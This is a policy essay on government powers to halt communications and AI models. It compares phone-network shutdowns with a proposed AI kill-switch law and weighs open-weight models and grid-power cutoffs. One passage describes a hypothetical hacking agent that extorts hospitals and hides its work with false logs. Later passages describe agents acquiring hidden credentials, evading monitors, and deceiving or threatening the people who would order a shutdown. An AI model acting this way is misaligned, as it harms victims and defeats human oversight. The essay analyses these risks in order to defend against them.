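The Department of Homeland Security has a more recent procedure, SOP 303, for shutting down mobile service in a single tunnel or bridge, or across an entire metropolitan area. State homeland security advisers are among those who can decide to use it. A critic quoted in Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks* says that officials wrote SOP 303 after they cut service in New York City following the 2005 London bombings and found they had no procedure for it.

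Benton Institute's *Court won't force US to divulge secret strategy* quotes an appeals court's description of SOP 303 as a "unified voluntary process" for shutting down and restoring service in emergencies such as the threat of a bomb set off by radio. Officials facing such a threat might need to act in minutes, and they might not want to publish every detail of the process.

EPIC sued for a copy of the procedure and won in the trial court. EPIC (2015) reports that the appeals court then let the department withhold it, though the department might still have to release parts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, but EPIC (2016) says the group obtained a redacted version. It is easy to defend keeping secret where police will cut service during a bomb threat, but harder to defend hiding from the public what evidence officials need and who checks their decision.

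#### Silent phones in San Francisco's stations

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which runs trains in the San Francisco area, cut mobile service in parts of its system on 11 August 2011, when it expected a protest. In a letter to customers, BART said it had credible information that the protest would endanger passengers, and cited a protest on 11 July. It acknowledged that the cut had stopped many passengers and their families from communicating. EPIC describes the August protest as peaceful.

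The phone cutoff could stop protesters from coordinating, but it could also stop an injured passenger from calling an ambulance. The ACLU added that cutting off phones ends all speech on the network, which police don't do when they control a crowd.

BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions* reports that the board unanimously adopted a new policy that December. The policy requires "strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity" that threatens people's safety, such as the use of phones to set off explosives, threatens property, or would substantially disrupt service. Route Fifty (2011) reports that the board took the decision away from the general manager and required a written procedure and prompt notice to first responders and the board of any interruption.

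The ACLU said the board had more or less admitted that the August shutdown would not have happened under the new policy. It also doubted that police who had to turn off a whole network to reach one phone could meet a proper standard of evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic's American customers similarly lost access to a model because the company couldn't separate them from foreigners.

FCC chairman Julius Genachowski said that any interruption of wireless service must clear "a high substantive and procedural bar", as Phone Scoop (2011) reports. The commission then asked for public comment on when government agencies should be able to interrupt it.

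### Who decides, what stops, and when

In October 2026, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, asked who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified. They called the answers "dangerously unclear". The powers described here answer the same questions in different ways:

| Power | Who decides | What can stop | When |
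|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers over communications | President | Radio stations, wire facilities | After proclaiming a war or threat of war or, for radio, another emergency |
| SOP 303 | State homeland security advisers, among others | Mobile service in one tunnel or across a city | Critical emergencies, such as a bomb threat |
| BART's 2011 policy | BART, under a written procedure | Mobile equipment in its own system | Strong evidence of an imminent unlawful threat |
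| June 2026 export letter | Commerce Secretary | Foreigners' access to two models | "Unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Anything from one account to a whole system | After one of four kinds of incident |

The bill's answers are clearer than those in the June letter, but incomplete. The bill defines an AI system escaping control broadly enough to cover minor misbehaviour. On paper, BART's policy sets a stricter test for turning off phone service in a few railway stations than the bill would for turning off a model that millions of people use.

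### Safeguards for an order to stop

#### A court order first

Police need a judge's approval before they wiretap someone, but it would be harder to require prior approval for every shutdown. Waiting a day for a wiretap order may lose police some evidence, whereas people could die if an AI system kept damaging a power grid for a day while a judge considered the order.

Congress could let an official order a shutdown that lapses after, say, 48 hours unless a judge extends it. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court and persuade a judge by 14 June that using Fable was an export, or access would have been restored.

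#### Review afterwards

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company could appeal, but in June a customer sued while Anthropic negotiated. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a reason not to challenge an order, even one it thinks is unlawful. Letting customers who suffer serious harm appeal would make review less dependent on the developer. A court could also agree to rule after access returns, so that officials would know whether they could issue a similar order again.

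#### Smaller steps

The graduated steps in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as disabling one of a model's abilities, are useful only if a company has already built the means to carry them out. In June, Anthropic's eventual remedy was a filter aimed at one technique, but it had to train the filter while Fable was offline.

A more precise shutdown can also require more information about customers. A law that made developers collect passport details so that they could cut off only foreigners would reduce the damage from a shutdown, but it would also create a new store of personal data for intruders to steal. Disabling one dangerous ability for everyone avoids this problem, so it will often be better when the danger comes from the model and not from particular customers.

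#### Warning the people who depend on it

Police can't warn the target of a wiretap without defeating its purpose. Officials usually have no such reason to keep a shutdown secret from a model's customers, though a warning could help an attacker who is one of those customers. The bill would require notice to users, but only after the order.

An hour's notice might be enough for a hospital to move its work to another model. If the danger allows no delay, the company could cut off everyone else immediately and keep the hospital's access running for that hour, provided it had identified such customers in advance. BART's policy suggests also telling emergency services promptly, so they can respond if people lose a service they need.

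Customers also need to know how a shutdown will end. SOP 303, as the court described it, covers restoring service as well as stopping it, but the bill has no procedure for bringing a model back. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what would lead him to lift the order. A business that knew the answer could have judged whether to wait for Fable or pay to rebuild its software around another model.

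## Would the capability reach the systems it is meant for?

An order to stop a model affects only the copies run by people who obey it. In June 2026 Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone because it controlled its customers' access. If a criminal had been running a similar model on a private server, the order would not have stopped it. Police have a similar problem with wiretaps. A carrier can deliver a suspect's messages as CALEA requires, and the police may still be unable to read them.

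### Wiretaps that police couldn't read

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps, 24% fewer than in 2024.

| Wiretaps in 2025 | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 873 | 862 | 1,735 |
| No usable report from the prosecutor | 249 | 80 | 329 |
| Met encryption | 296 | 229 | 525 |
| Met encryption that officials couldn't undo | 269 | 217 | 486 |

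When officials encountered encryption, they failed to decrypt the communications about 93% of the time. These 486 failures were 28% of all authorised wiretaps, or about 35% excluding the 329 for which the courts have no details from a prosecutor.

In 2015, state police encountered encryption in only seven wiretaps and federal agents in six, out of more than 4,000 nationwide (The Intercept, 2016). Critics of mandated access, including Bankston, used numbers like these to argue that police didn't need a new law. The 2025 figures no longer support that argument.

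The new figures may exaggerate the problem because they count wiretaps rather than messages. A wiretap on a suspect who encrypted some texts but also made ordinary phone calls could be among the 486 even if police heard the calls.

The wiretap counts also leave out a lot. Police who expect to find only encrypted messages may never apply for a wiretap. The average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, which is a good reason not to start one that will probably fail. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) says the count excludes foreign-intelligence wiretaps, interceptions to which one party consented and most pen registers. The counts also don't cover the separate problem of locked phones that police have seized.

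The number of authorised wiretaps has fallen 58% since 2015, but much of the latest drop is due to a cleared backlog rather than encryption. The Drug Enforcement Administration had worked through a backlog of cases in 2024, so its count fell from 1,157 to 416. The Intercept (2015) quoted an FBI official, Amy Hess, admitting that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data" on how often encryption blocks investigations. Without a count of the wiretaps that police never requested because of encryption, we can't tell how much larger the problem is than the recorded cases suggest.

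The mandate still works in most cases. Investigators encountered no encryption in more than three in five of the wiretaps with a prosecutor's report. Many suspects evidently still use ordinary calls and texts, even though free encrypted apps are easy to find.

### Models that run outside the developer's service

When someone else runs an open-weight model, its developer can't record the prompts, suspend the user's access or recall the copies. How serious this is depends on what the models can do.

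*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

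Most other estimates are longer. They come from *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI; the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best American model | 177 days |
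| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall score, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

Models may do better on public questions because the questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. If so, the longer estimates are more accurate. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

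Even a lag of several months is short compared with the time needed to pass a law. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher overall than Fable 5 on general tests. Its trained parameters became available for anyone to download on 4 November, less than five months after the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline. Kimi may still be worse at hacking, the ability that worried officials, since open-weight models tend to lag further in that area. But open-weight models are already useful to attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates.

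Running such a model is harder than downloading it. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a good home graphics card. Most users would have to rent machines, and the compute provider could identify them and end the job if ordered to, even if confidential computing hid what the model was doing.

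This backstop gets weaker as small models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. The backstop also works only if the order applies where the compute provider is. An American official can't compel a data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate, and Moonshot itself is in China.

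Current American policy largely leaves out open-weight models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but it doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Restricting open models could also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

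### A licensed copy that the developer can't stop

A closed model can also end up outside its developer's control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University Climate Solutions Lab, 28 October 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized company that licenses a leading model for private use. The company adapts the model into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

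Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring finds nothing wrong.

Most of the proposed rules would do little here. The company would pass a know-your-customer check because it is genuine and its account is verified. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't apply to it, because a mid-sized business is unlikely to reach the bill's revenue threshold.

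Colgan and colleagues set out six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped control, from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its access | Developer, cloud company | It holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
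| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, shared data centres | Officials miss a connection; their legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
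| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The bill's required capabilities correspond mainly to the second and third steps. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of trouble with the first two steps, because agents in tests have obtained passwords and accounts their operators didn't know about and may be able to avoid monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are generally becoming harder to monitor.

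If each of the six steps had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all six would fail together once in a million cases. But the failures may not be independent, because a capable system could cause several at once. It could feed its operators false information so that nobody raised an alarm, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out.

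### Why officials couldn't just cut the power

Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut-off "at best a weak backstop" against an escaped system. Their main finding is that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity quickly enough. Officials might not know where it was running, their legal powers are uncertain, and backup power could keep it going. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

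This finding matters in a fairly narrow range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system runs on machines that officials can identify. The licensed agent in the example is one such case, and a willing data-centre operator could turn its machines off. In an extreme emergency, by contrast, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. And if an agent could move to new computers faster than people could find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably wouldn't work even with perfect legal authority.

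Cutting grid power may not stop an AI system, because data centres have backup power to keep them running. Colgan and colleagues report that backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, after which the affected data centres ran on backup power for several days. An agent running in one of those data centres could have kept working throughout.

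Existing emergency orders are designed to have the same effect. Before a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised two grid operators and the electricity company Duke Energy to tell data centres to switch on their backup generators (Fortune, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports a similar order in October. Both orders were meant to free up electricity for other customers while the data centres ran on their own supply.

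PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, has proposed going somewhat further. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that it wants a registry of large electricity users and the authority, in an emergency, to move them onto backup power or make them use less if they haven't brought their own supply to the grid. A registry could help officials locate a big data centre. But running a model takes far less computing than training one, so a dangerous agent might be in a building too small to be listed.

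Officials would also have to consider how suddenly disconnecting data centres would affect everyone else's electricity. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, calls for new reliability rules after Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Disconnecting a single building would be much safer, but officials would need to know which one to disconnect.

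Some AI companies plan data centres with their own power plants and no grid connection, so a utility couldn't cut off their power. Fewer of these may be built than the companies hope. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes investors' doubts about their reliability and cost.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. This criticism is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large operators keep working controls, but it applies well to the bill's treatment of copies that those operators don't run.

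### What partial coverage is worth

Supporters of a mandate can reply that it doesn't need to reach every model. A few large companies run the most capable models, and new dangers are likely to appear in those first. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since it mainly involved an unreleased model that OpenAI could stop. On hacking, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

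Current estimates suggest that this advantage lasts about three to ten months for any particular ability. A shutdown order could give software companies time to fix flaws and hospitals time to prepare, but it couldn't keep the ability out of circulation for long. If the lag stays in that range, people will be able to download, sometime in 2027, a model as good as Fable 5.2, the leader on Raschka's index in December 2026.

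The few large companies could stay ahead for much longer, because their models keep improving too. The lags that Raschka calculates for major open-weight models at release show no steady decline since 2024:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Hacking ability may be an exception, since AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7.

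Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether closed models stay ahead of open ones in the long term depends more on economics than on ability. Developers need revenue to pay for better models, and closed models bring it in by doing valuable tasks that open ones can't yet do. On this evidence their lead will probably last at least another year, though nobody can be confident that it will last five. It could end abruptly if a leading company published its best model's parameters.

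Partial coverage is less useful for a duty to store conversations. Someone planning a crime could avoid being recorded by switching to an open-weight model, while the developer of the service they left would still store everyone else's conversations. Some criminals wouldn't bother to switch, just as many suspects still make unencrypted calls. The attacker in British Columbia, for example, used ChatGPT. But the people most worth monitoring are the most likely to take precautions.

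Reports of computing use can also cover customers who run downloaded models on rented machines, though they would still miss most small users.

For AI systems that nobody can bring back under control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that the systems have fewer ways to attack. A hospital that fixes its software flaws and can work offline is better protected whether the attacking agent runs at OpenAI, in a rented data centre or abroad.
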